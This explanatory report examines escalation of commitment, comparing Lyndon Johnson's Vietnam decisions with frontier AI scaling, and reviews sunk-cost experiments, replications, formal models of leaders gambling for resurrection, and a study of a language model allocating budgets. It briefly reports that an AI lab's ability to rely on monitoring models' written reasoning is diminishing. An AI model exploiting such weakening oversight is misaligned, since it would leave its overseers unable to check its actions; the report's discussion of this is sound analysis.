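# Why leaders keep escalating risky projects they doubt, from Vietnam to frontier AI

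## What does it mean to escalate a project one doubts?

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing or was a mistake. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s in bank loans, software projects, hiring and professional sport, and they have used the Vietnam War as an example from early on. Escalation is hardest to explain when the person in charge already had doubts, since someone who believes in a project has an obvious reason to continue.

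On 27 May 1964 President Lyndon Johnson talked by telephone with McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, about South Vietnam, whose government the United States was supporting against communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. "I don't think it's worth fighting for," Johnson said, "and I don't think we can get out" (*Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, University of Virginia Press). His administration had already begun preparing plans to bomb the North. Five days later 55 people met in Honolulu to discuss the war, and State Department records list a "program for wider actions" among the working groups' subjects. By the summer of 1965 American combat troops were fighting in South Vietnam.

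On 6 September 2026 OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay in which its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier. On the day of the essay it also reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* pointed out that Pachocki did not announce an immediate slowdown. OpenAI said that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (Fortune, 2026).

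Several terms from the AI case recur in this report. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Scaling is making models more capable chiefly by training them with more computing power; Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to hold acceptable values. Pachocki distinguishes whether a system tries to do its assigned task from whether it acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. When he writes about the long term, he means the second. Monitoring means checking what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress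 could continue into it.

### Escalation or persistence?

California's Department of Social Services began a statewide computer system for child support in 1992, under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995 the system was unfinished and its estimated cost had reached $260 million. In January 1997 an independent firm concluded that the problems were probably beyond repair. The state cancelled the project that November, at a final cost of perhaps $345 million. *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the case and cites a survey in which information systems auditors found some degree of escalation in 30% to 40% of all information systems projects.

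Few people would defend the last ten months of that project, but plenty of troubled projects deserve more money. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for cases where someone continues despite objective evidence against continuing. Used this way, the term implies that the decision is wrong, so anyone who applies it to a live decision should show what the evidence supported at the time. The outcome is a poor guide to that, because the same decision, made at the same odds, looks like escalation if the venture collapses and like grit if it recovers.

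Sunk costs are money, time or lives already spent that no later decision can recover. Economists advise ignoring them and comparing only the costs and gains still ahead. Suppose a company plans a factory that will cost $100 million and be worth $120 million. After it has spent $30 million, the forecast value drops. Finishing would take another $70 million, so the company should stop if the new forecast is $65 million but finish if it is $75 million. In the second case, the factory will lose $25 million overall, but stopping would lose $30 million. So a manager can know that a project will end in a loss and still be right to complete it.

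Wars do not provide figures like these, and it can be hard to say which costs are sunk. In *The President's News Conference of July 28, 1965*, fourteen months after the call with Bundy, Johnson (1965) defended the war by citing the promises of three presidents over 11 years and the thousands of South Vietnamese who had died. The deaths were a sunk cost in the strict sense. The promises were only partly sunk, since breaking one may change how allies and enemies behave afterwards, which would be a future cost. People who agreed entirely about sunk costs could still disagree about the size of that future cost, which is a factual question.

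A useful check is to ask whether someone with no history in the project would continue it, given the same evidence. Andrew Grove and Gordon Moore, who ran the chipmaker Intel, tried this in the mid-1980s, when their memory-chip business was in trouble. According to WGBH (2012), Grove asked what "the new guy" would do if somebody took over the company and got rid of them both. Moore answered that the new guy would get out of memory. They decided to do it themselves, though the conversation had taught them nothing new about memory chips. Intel laid off more than 7,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, and turned to microprocessors, until then a side business.

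There is some field evidence that newcomers decide differently. Kelly and Milkman cite research finding that banks were more likely to cut their commitment to problem loans after a change of executives. But newcomers can also take on a predecessor's commitment. Kellogg School of Management's *Don’t stand by me* (2009) summarises experiments by Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky in which people took over an auction from an earlier bidder. Those who shared a birthday with that bidder made many more bids, and lost significantly more money, than the others. If such a slight connection can carry a commitment over, a successor hand-picked by the previous leader may not judge a project as an outsider would.

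An outsider may also be right to doubt a project and still let it continue. Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in November 1989 and inherited Taurus, a project to settle share trades without paper. By his own account in MIT Sloan Management Review, he doubted it from the start and raised his concerns with the chairman and leading bankers, but concluded that he could do little to stop it and let it run. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993, after spending more than £80 million. Securities firms in the City had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for it.

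The outsider test also has a gap that matters for the comparison with AI. A newcomer takes over the job as well as the project, and the job may reward continuing. A new president in 1964 would have faced the same election, and a new head of an AI company would face the same competitors. If the newcomer would also continue, that is decent evidence that attachment to the past doesn't explain the decision, but it doesn't show that continuing is good for anyone else.

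De-escalation, the opposite process, means reducing, pausing or ending a commitment, by choice or under compulsion. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review also includes redirecting a commitment, as when Denver's mayor decided to open the city's new airport with baggage carts in place of most of a failing automated system. By that standard, an AI company could de-escalate without closing, for example by delaying a training run. Moving the computing power to another run of the same size would not count.

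### Doubt about success and doubt about safety

Johnson mainly doubted that the war would work. He told Bundy in a phone call that he did not think the United States could fight 10,000 miles from home "and ever get anywhere". He also feared what the war might set off, since he believed China was coming into it and saw another Korea ahead. Still, an assurance of a quick and contained victory would have answered most of the worries he raised on the call.

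The same kind of assurance would make the worry at OpenAI worse. Pachocki expects scaling to work, with jumps in capability over the next few years at least as large as the recent ones. He worries that no one is prepared for the consequences.

Theories of escalation mostly address the first kind of doubt. For Kelly and Milkman, the risk arises when someone commits resources in the hope of a good outcome and then gets disappointing results. One standard explanation for continuing after such a disappointment is self-justification: people want to show themselves or others that the original decision was right. Another is that people take bigger risks to avoid accepting a loss. A company whose models keep improving has no comparable disappointment, at least if it judges itself by what its models can do, so the theory doesn't transfer directly from Vietnam to AI.

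It might still apply if the project's aim is instead described as AI that is both capable and safe. That project has had bad news of the ordinary kind. OpenAI's main bet for monitoring its models has been to read their written reasoning, and Pachocki reports that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the project is failing depends on how fast safety has to improve relative to capability, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. Pachocki warns that safety may not improve fast enough.

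Backers of a failed project also usually share in the loss, whereas backers of a dangerous success may collect the gains first, while much of the risk falls on people who had no say. The result of the outsider test can then depend on who the outsider is. Given the same evidence, an incoming executive with shares in the company might continue the project, while a member of the public might stop it.

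None of this shows that continuing is a mistake. Pachocki gives reasons that concern the future, and he considers the strongest to be the need to build defences against dangerous AI made by others. If he is right about that, someone with no history at OpenAI might also continue, though perhaps more slowly. He also warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

### Doubt in private and doubt in public

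Johnson told Bundy by telephone that Vietnam was not worth fighting for. Six days later, in *The President's News Conference*, Johnson (1964) set out the themes of American policy in Southeast Asia, the first of which was "America keeps her word". Voters and most members of Congress had no way of knowing what he had said on the call. Opponents of Taurus also kept quiet, because the project had become too important to London's standing for anyone to attack openly. Pachocki, by contrast, published his doubts on his employer's website.

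Secrecy matters because it keeps the doubt from people who might act on it and makes turning back more awkward for the leader. Kelly and Milkman observe that people tend to punish decision makers for inconsistency. They give the example of John Kerry, whose opponents called him a "flip flopper" in the 2004 presidential election after he changed his view of the Iraq War. A president who has spoken only of resolve would have to explain a withdrawal that nobody had been prepared for, while one who has already warned that a pause may be necessary could pause and claim to be consistent.

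On that reasoning, public doubt ought to make de-escalation easier. But it could also replace de-escalation if people who have warned of the risks then feel, or seem to others, less to blame for carrying on. Warning about the whole field also differs from admitting doubts about one's own project. Pachocki wrote that "no lab" had done enough, and asked for voluntary slowdowns, shared safety standards and international coordination. But he also said that OpenAI would unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed, a commitment outsiders can at least try to check.

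### What can show why people went on?

It is much easier to establish that a leader had doubts than to establish why the leader continued. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers can make some participants responsible for an earlier bad decision, let others inherit it, and compare how much each group goes on to invest. If participants are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups points to responsibility as the cause. But investing hypothetical money for an afternoon is very different from running a war, and the laboratory results are not entirely secure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports that preregistered replications, with plans fixed in advance, gave only partial support to Barry Staw's influential 1976 study of personal responsibility.

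Archival records date from much closer to the decision. The tape of 27 May preserves what Johnson said before anyone knew how the war would end, and historians can check it against other papers. Bundy told him on the call that Michael Forrestal, a member of the National Security Council staff, thought they should be ready to move "a little bit". The University of Virginia Press edition of the transcript compares this with Forrestal's memorandum and notes that Bundy understated how much it dwelt on the weakness of the South Vietnamese government and the disorder in American policy. Even so, a private conversation does not reliably show what a speaker believes. In the same call Johnson said that if you run from the Communists they may chase you into your own kitchen, and he called one senator's case against escalation spineless. He may have been arguing with himself, or drawing Bundy out.

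Later recollections are weaker evidence of doubt than records from the time. Rawlins described his early doubts about Taurus in an interview, and a chief executive whose project collapsed has a reason to remember having doubted it.

Most of the evidence about AI companies comes from public statements, which show what people were willing to say under their own names. Pachocki may sincerely want the "widely mandated safety bars" he calls for, but the rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so a company thinking only of its own position might call for them too. Such statements deserve more weight when making them hurts the speaker's interests, or when conduct changes afterwards.

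In a formal model, a theorist writes down what a leader stands to gain or lose from each option, then works out what a leader who sees the situation clearly would choose. Sometimes that leader would continue with a bad project, because stopping means certain loss of office. In those cases, self-deception isn't needed to explain the behaviour. Only the records of what people said and did can help settle whether that incentive moved Johnson, or moves anyone at OpenAI.

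## What have experiments shown about why people escalate?

Most experiments on escalation derive from a business case that Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, gave to about 240 business students. The case describes a company with falling profits. In 1967, a finance executive looks at ten years of figures for two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and must give all of a $10 million research and development budget to one of them. In 1972, the executive has another $20 million and can split it between the divisions in any proportion.

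About half of the students made both decisions. The others took over in 1972 and read that an earlier executive had made the first one. Staw told some students in each group that the division chosen in 1967 had returned to profit while the other had declined further, and he told the rest the opposite.

According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had made the first choice themselves put an average of 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their original division after bad results, compared with 46.0% (about $9.2 million) after good results. The results made less difference to students who had inherited the choice. Those who inherited a failing division gave it far less than students who had chosen it themselves.

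The effect of bad results depended on who had made the decision, which statisticians call an interaction. This rules out the explanation that the students simply thought a struggling division needed more investment, since those who inherited the division should have thought the same. Staw explained the result as self-justification.

In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed that students' preferences explain the effect of responsibility. Chance decided which students got to choose, but those students then picked the division they preferred, while the others were given someone else's choice. A student who had found good reasons to back Consumer Products might still believe them five years later and blame the losses on bad luck, without acting out of wounded pride. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the case doesn't contain enough information to work out which division would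 earn more on new money. A sensible person could defend either, so it is hard to say that anyone in the experiment made a mistake.

### When the job is at risk

People also justify themselves to others, especially to those who can dismiss them. Fox and Staw tested this in *The trapped administrator* (1979), the laboratory study closest to the situation of a leader who fears removal. Business students played an administrator in a simulation, and the researchers varied the administrator's job security and the amount of resistance the policy had met. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the "trapped" administrators showed more commitment to their earlier course than the others.

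Nobody in the simulation could lose a real job, so the students were acting out what they thought an administrator in trouble would do. But the fear they acted out has some basis. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and found that observers trusted people who escalated more than people who didn't, and entrusted them with 29% more money. They also conclude that people who escalate are trustworthy, so the observers may have been right. Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who escalated as more competent, warm and confident when there had been an earlier investment, and as less so when there hadn't.

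If observers behave like this outside the laboratory, a leader can know that a project is failing and still expect others to think better of them for continuing. Better information about the project wouldn't solve this problem, because the leader isn't deceiving themselves about the failure.

### Money already spent

Staw's comparison can't show what sunk costs do by themselves, because all of his students knew that $10 million had gone into the first division, no matter who had allocated it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tried to isolate the effect of sunk costs, partly with real money. The first 60 people to ask for season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Once they had their tickets, all of them had the same reasons to go to a play or stay at home. Over the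 first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups.

The evidence for this famous result is fairly weak. Arkes and Blumer analyzed data from only 54 people, after leaving out six who had bought tickets as couples. The differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers had predicted their direction and used a more lenient one-sided test. Over the last five plays, they found no significant difference between the groups.

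Their hypothetical questions produced much larger effects. In one, the president of an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the research money to finish its plane, 41 said yes. Other students read that the company had spent nothing so far and that an employee had proposed putting the last $1 million of research funds into such a plane, with the same competitor already selling a better one. Only 10 of these 60 students said yes.

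Part of that gap may be sensible, because in the first version a little more money buys a $10 million plane, while in the second $1 million buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, with the same result, 10 out of 60. But the company then had to spend the whole $10 million, so no group could get the expensive plane for the price of finishing it without having already invested in it.

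Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions has a similar weakness. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, but the sunk cost may not explain their choice. When Arkes and Blumer changed the story so that the student had won a choice between the two trips and paid for neither, 44 of 86 still chose Michigan. Perhaps people assume that the more expensive trip is better, even when told they would enjoy the other more.

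The plane question is better evidence about doubt, because many of the students who wanted to finish the plane probably expected it to lose money. Of the students who faced that choice, 85% wanted to finish. Arkes and Blumer asked another group to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those who read that the company had already spent $10 million gave an average of 41 out of 100, and those who read that it would be starting afresh gave 34. Past spending made people somewhat more hopeful, but they still thought failure more likely than success.

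Arkes and Blumer argue that people escalate because they hate to appear wasteful. They mention the argument, common during the Vietnam War, that stopping short of victory would waste the lives already lost. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a recent replication of later work by Arkes, partly supports this idea. Two of the three studies replicated, and in one scenario participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

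This effect also occurs in people who aren't personally responsible for the investment. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline in the third person, 37 of 58 students still wanted to finish the plane, fewer than before but still a majority. Sunk costs can therefore sway advisers, legislators and voters who had nothing to do with the original decision, and a project's backers can exploit that. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, because "no one in their right mind will stop us" once there were a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground.

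### Sorting the causes

By the late 1980s researchers had proposed so many causes that Staw and Jerry Ross sorted them into four groups.

Project causes come from the project itself. Research spending, for example, usually brings losses before it brings revenue, so early losses are little help in deciding whether to stop. Psychological causes come from the person deciding, such as the wish to prove an earlier choice right. Social causes come from relations with other people, such as observers' trust in people who persist. Organisational causes come from an institution's rules, politics and identity. The usual example is Pan American World Airways, which sold its most profitable assets as losses mounted after deregulation but kept the airline, because running an airline was central to the company's identity.

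Dustin Sleesman, Donald Conlon, Gerry McNamara and Jonathan Miles used much the same scheme in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Among psychological causes, they found that people escalated more when they had already spent more money or time, bore responsibility for the first decision, felt their self-image was under threat, or were close to finishing. People who had said they preferred the original option also escalated more, which fits Schulz-Hardt's reading of Staw. People escalated less when they had information about other uses for the money, when the decision was riskier, and when they expected regret.

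The results for social causes are more mixed. Strong group identity was most clearly linked to escalation, while public evaluation of the decision and resistance from other people had little connection with it. The weak result for resistance fits poorly with Fox and Staw's study, since resistance to the policy was one of the two factors they varied. There were few studies of organisational causes to combine. Among those, agency problems mattered most, where the person deciding has different interests from the organisation that bears the cost.

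The best evidence is therefore about the causes that are easiest to test in experiments. A psychologist can tell a student that $10 million is gone, but can't easily build a ministry or a company with its own factions. Organisational causes shouldn't be assumed weak just because there is little experimental evidence about them. The faults of individual studies also carry over into a meta-analysis. If researchers tended to publish experiments that found an effect and shelve those that didn't, the combined estimates will be too large.

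### Which results survive replication?

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where participants were responsible for the earlier decision and then received bad news about it. They found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 participants in that study put an average of 46% of the money into the failing division.

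Armstrong and colleagues expected to find escalation when they moved Staw's case from research spending to advertising and product design. They kept his figures and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. In five of the seven, students put less into their original division after bad news than after good. The average share across all seven was 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. No group inherited the decision, so these experiments can't test the effect of responsibility. They do count against the simpler claim that people who chose a project give it more because it is failing.

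Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated Staw's research-spending experiment with all four of his groups, a Polish translation of his text and 50% more participants. People put more money into the successful division. Whether they had chosen it made no detectable difference, and there was no sign of an interaction between choice and outcome. Unlike Staw, the team did not ask the responsible participants to explain their first choice briefly in writing. This might have weakened the feeling of responsibility, but an effect that depends on one written explanation would be weak support for a theory of why leaders escalate wars.

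Other results fall in between. The 2025 preregistered replication partly supported Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested the idea using the standard protocols of experimental economics. They found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, but that people can escalate without them.

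There is less evidence for one popular explanation, that people responsible for a failure look for information that favours their choice. A much-cited 1987 study suggested this, but Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no such bias when they repeated the study with a far larger sample, or in two improved follow-up experiments.

Results on sunk costs are mixed as well, and the type of experiment seems to matter. The article in Economics and Business Review cites work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, who gave the same people both hypothetical scenarios and a behavioural task. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios, but it reversed in the task, where people who had invested more were less inclined to continue. The article also cites Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, who replicated the sunk-cost effect.

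The findings that hold up are narrower than the textbook version. People don't generally put more money into whatever is failing, and in several of these experiments they moved it towards what was succeeding. People can escalate more when they made the original decision themselves, most plausibly when they face a real loss, but this effect depends on details that nobody fully understands. Sunk costs reliably change what people say about some imaginary projects, but it is much less certain that they change what people do with their own money.

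### Language models take the test

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's case to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model from April 2025, 500 times in each of the four groups. After bad results, the model gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if it had inherited that choice. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. This is close to the opposite of Staw's result, even though the prompt for the responsible condition warned that the executive's job depended on sound judgment.

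In a second experiment, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it endorsed a plan to reinvest in the failing division in none of 500 runs. But it endorsed a plan to switch to the better division in only 63 of 500, so it may simply have been reluctant to agree with a vice president whose last decision had gone badly.

The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages after making the first choice and receiving bad news. They escalated in 115 of 249 runs when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, but in 249 of 251 when they were equals. Human groups have shown a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001), groups of three put more into the failing option of Staw's case than individuals did, though only after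 several rounds of decisions.

The near-unanimous escalation among equals needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The average share going to Consumer Products is reported as 46% in one condition, 99% in the other and 49% overall, which can't be right for two conditions of almost equal size. The first two figures are identical to the escalation rates, so they may have been entered by mistake.

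In their last experiment, Barkett and colleagues told the model to play a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, feared for his or her job, and was paying for a divorce and a child's college tuition. The model gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. There was no comparison group without this backstory, so we can't tell which part of it mattered. The stock options may also have given the executive a sound personal reason to support the division, whether or not that was good for the company. The model may also have just been playing the character it was given.

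These results come from only one model, and OpenAI has since released far stronger ones. Still, the model, which was trained on human writing, didn't escalate when given only a business case, but did when the scenario included colleagues and a personal stake. This matters for the research method because most experiments on students leave those out.

### Students and heads of state

Chatman and Flynn (2005) observe in *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research* that the average laboratory participant would struggle to represent an officer of a large organisation, and that senior executives are reluctant to take part in research. Staw's participants were undergraduates who earned course credit, worked with imaginary money and had no colleagues to answer to.

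This could bias the results in either direction. Real stakes might make people more careful, as the reversed sunk-cost effect in the behavioural task hints, or they might make failure more painful to admit. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied a decision about selling expenses in a functioning organisation. They found no tendency to favour failing investments, and suggested that this might be because the decision was familiar. If they are right, laboratory experiments may exaggerate escalation in routine business but still be a fair guide to decisions that a leader faces only once or twice, such as whether to enter a war.

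Training and seniority don't seem to protect people much against escalation. Arkes and Blumer put their ski question to economics students who had covered sunk costs that same term, and about a third chose the expensive trip, the same proportion as among students who had never taken economics. Sleesman and colleagues found that experience and expertise were associated with more escalation. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that the effect of an earlier failure on later escalation depended on whether the mistake had been to persist with a bad project or to abandon a promising one.

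Even if Staw's result were secure, it would not fit either Vietnam or AI very neatly. In May 1964 Johnson had inherited a commitment that was going badly, and Staw's students escalated much less when they inherited a choice that was going badly. Self-justification should have influenced Johnson more from 1965, once he had sent combat troops himself. The founders of AI companies chose scaling themselves, but their models have kept improving. When Staw's students got good news about a choice they had made themselves, they put less than half of the new money into it.

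## When does continuing pay the leader and harm everyone else?

Most of the explanations that psychologists have tested on students treat escalation as the decision-maker's mistake. A leader can also escalate without making a mistake, because the leader and the public stand to lose different things. If ending a failing war would certainly end the leader's career, continuing is worth something to the leader even if it has only a poor chance of saving that career, while other people bear most of the losses.

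### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a leader takes a bad bet because stopping means certain loss of office or standing, while the bet leaves some chance of keeping them. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced it to the way citizens control leaders in foreign conflicts. A head of state knows much more than the public about a war's prospects, so the public can't tell whether a decision was sensible at the time and has to judge it by the outcome. The threat of dismissal after a bad outcome discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on.

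On this account, the public can't just drop its threat to dismiss leaders who fail. If it forgave every failure, leaders would have no reason to prolong lost wars, but they would also have less reason to avoid starting foolish ones. Judging by outcomes also means the public will sometimes dismiss a leader who made the best possible decision and was unlucky.

The numbers in this example are invented. A leader must either stop a failing project or continue it.

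| Choice and result | Probability | Leader | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | certain | −10 | −1 |
| Continue: success | 30% | +5 | +5 |
| Continue: later failure | 60% | −10 | −5 |
| Continue: catastrophe | 10% | −10 | −100 |

The leader expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = −5.5 from continuing, which is better than the −10 from stopping. Society expects 0.3 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −11.5 from continuing, which is worse than the −1 from stopping. The leader may know every figure in the table and still continue. The risk of catastrophe worsens this conflict of interest, but the conflict would exist without it. If that 10% were ordinary failure instead, society would expect −2 from continuing and would still do better to stop.

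Let p be the probability of success, W the leader's prize for success and L the leader's loss from being removed from office. Stopping gives the leader −L, while continuing gives an expected pW − (1 − p)L. Continuing is better for the leader by p(W + L), so a leader with any prize to win will continue at any chance of success, however small. The probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, because the leader loses L whether the failure is ordinary or catastrophic. If every failure in the example were catastrophic, continuing would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. The leader would still expect −5.5, while society would expect −68.5.

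Now suppose that a catastrophe happens with probability q, and that the leader then loses D, which is more than L. Continuing has an expected value of pW − (1 − p − q)L − qD, so the leader continues only when p(W + L) exceeds q(D − L). If D is 100, the left side is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 and the right side is 0.1 × 90 = 9, so the same leader stops.

But sharing in the catastrophe doesn't fully align the leader's interests with society's. If the chance of catastrophe were 4% and ordinary failure made up the difference, the right side would fall to 3.6 and the leader would continue, even though society would expect −5.8 from continuing and −1 from stopping. In AI, a leader may believe that a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. That is a strong reason to stop, but the leader might still continue if the risk seemed small enough, or if stopping wouldn't remove it because rivals would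 continue anyway.

The example also assumes that stopping hurts the leader as much as failing does. In the first version, the leader would stop if the personal loss from stopping were below 5.5, the expected loss from a 55% chance of dismissal. Some leaders do survive defeat. Cato Institute's *Why Putin May Endure* gives the example of Gamal Abdel Nasser, who lost the 1967 war with Israel and was still in office when he died three years later. The decision depends on the leader's own estimate of the danger of stopping, and a leader who overestimates it may gamble unnecessarily.

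### Would a better-informed public help?

Downs and Rocke trace the problem to what citizens can't see, which implies that giving citizens the same information as leaders would solve it. But *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which leaders gamble even when everyone has the same information.

In their model, a war's outcome is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better for the leader's country. The leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a selectorate, the people with a say in who rules. Each member is more likely to support the leader if the outcome is better. Suppose there are 200 members and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the outcome. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who settles for a certain 0.4 has about an 8% chance of keeping office. A strategy with equal chances of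 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to 46%. But a leader who can settle for 0.6 has a 92% chance of keeping office, which an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would cut to 54%.

So the same leader, with no particular taste for danger, would take risks when losing and avoid them when winning. The people who decide whether a leader stays in power would be better off if they could promise not to punish one who started from a bad position. But nobody would believe the promise, because they would have no reason to keep the leader after a bad outcome.

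### The desperate proposal

In practice, an adviser usually has to argue for the gamble. Daniel Ellsberg was a defence analyst who worked on the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, and later leaked them. In *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (1999), he described a form of argument that he kept finding in documents about the Vietnam decisions of 1961. He thought it irrational on its face, but noticed that it usually succeeded.

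The adviser says that the recommended course is the only one with any chance of winning. Or the adviser says that it is the only one that rules out a clear defeat in the short run, or the one that makes such a defeat least likely. Some proposals make both claims. They leave out how likely victory is, how much harm failure would do compared with failing in some other way, and whether victory would be worth what it took to achieve. In the invented example, an adviser could truthfully say that continuing was the only option with any chance of success without mentioning the 10% risk of catastrophe.

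According to Ellsberg, this reasoning would make sense only on a scale with two values, 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. That scale leaves out stalemates, ruinous victories and the fact that some defeats are worse than others. Goemans and Fey's leaders use the same scale for their jobs, with 1 for staying in office and 0 for removal. Ellsberg argues that leaders tend to judge the whole decision on this scale because by "defeat" they usually mean damage to their own power, prestige or hold on office.

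He also claims that leaders act as if personal and social disaster were equally bad. His examples of social disaster include a hopeless war, enormous loss of life and even irreversible damage to the planet. The claim applies when the personal loss is certain and soon, while the social disaster is uncertain and usually later. He doesn't think a sane leader would choose certain mass death over certain defeat in an election. In the notation above, a leader who treats the two disasters as equally bad sets D equal to L, and the risk of catastrophe no longer affects the decision.

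The inequality omits timing. A leader who postpones failure keeps the job in the meantime, even if the project has no chance of success. Ellsberg's better-known model of Vietnam, the stalemate machine, depends on presidents wanting to avoid losing before the next election.

He also states as an empirical rule that there is "no limit" to the number of people a leader will endanger to avoid an otherwise certain loss of power. To test that, someone would have to count the leaders who faced this choice and accepted defeat. They would also have to exclude leaders who sincerely thought defeat would be a disaster for the country, since those leaders might make the same choice and use the same words as leaders protecting their own power.

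In January 1917, Germany decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships without warning. By Goemans and Fey's account, German leaders expected to lose a long war. They had refused to reward the working class with political reform, and feared that a peace without gains would bring down the monarchy. Submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. The generals knew this, and on 8 January Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg summed up a meeting with the words "We count upon war with America".

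The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble. When conservatives asked him in spring 1916 how else he would get an acceptable peace, he pointed to the offensive at Verdun. They asked again that autumn, after Verdun had failed, and he had no answer. When he then asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked where he expected to be by autumn if Germany had not used its submarines and had to beg for peace. The Admiralty's argument fits Ellsberg's description of a desperate proposal almost exactly. The United States entered the war in April 1917.

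Goemans and Fey deliberately chose a case in which the gamble arguably decisively influenced history, and they acknowledge that it can't replace a test on many wars. The case also doesn't cleanly separate the leaders' interests from the country's. General Erich Ludendorff thought defeat was inevitable if the war dragged on, so a German with no position to lose might have taken the same gamble. The best evidence that the leaders were protecting themselves is the peace terms they wanted. They demanded land and payments to reward the population, yet they were prepared to restore Belgium on conditions, even though the army objected and Germany would have been harder to defend.

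### Do leaders with more to lose fight for longer?

Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, studied a worldwide random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. She counted as culpable any leader who had led the government or the rebels when the war began, or who had close political or family ties to the person who did. Culpable leaders were more likely than others to be punished when a war went badly, with punishments ranging from removal to death.

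Culpable leaders also fought for longer. With other factors held at typical values, a war had a 14.3% chance of ending in a given year if neither side had a culpable leader, 7.3% if one side did, and 4.8% if both did. When wars ended, culpable leaders had a 15% chance of having made political concessions, compared with 61% for others. Their chance of an extreme outcome, either total defeat or major victory, was 68%, compared with 19% for others. One would expect people who gamble to have more extreme results in both directions.

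Prorok also suggests why a leader might treat a moderate failure and a terrible one alike. A company can tie a manager's pay to performance by contract, whereas a leader's supporters can usually only remove the leader, and only after the fact.

These figures don't show that fear of punishment was the cause. Self-justification could produce much the same pattern, since the people who started a war have the most to justify. Prorok also considers whether some leaders are true believers, and responds with the case of Paulo Lukamba Gato. As a senior member of UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola, Gato had favoured fighting on. But when he took over after the death of its leader, Jonas Savimbi, he quickly accepted a settlement that Savimbi had rejected. The case suggests that a leader's position matters more than his beliefs, but government troops were advancing at the time, so Gato may also have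 expected to gain less from fighting.

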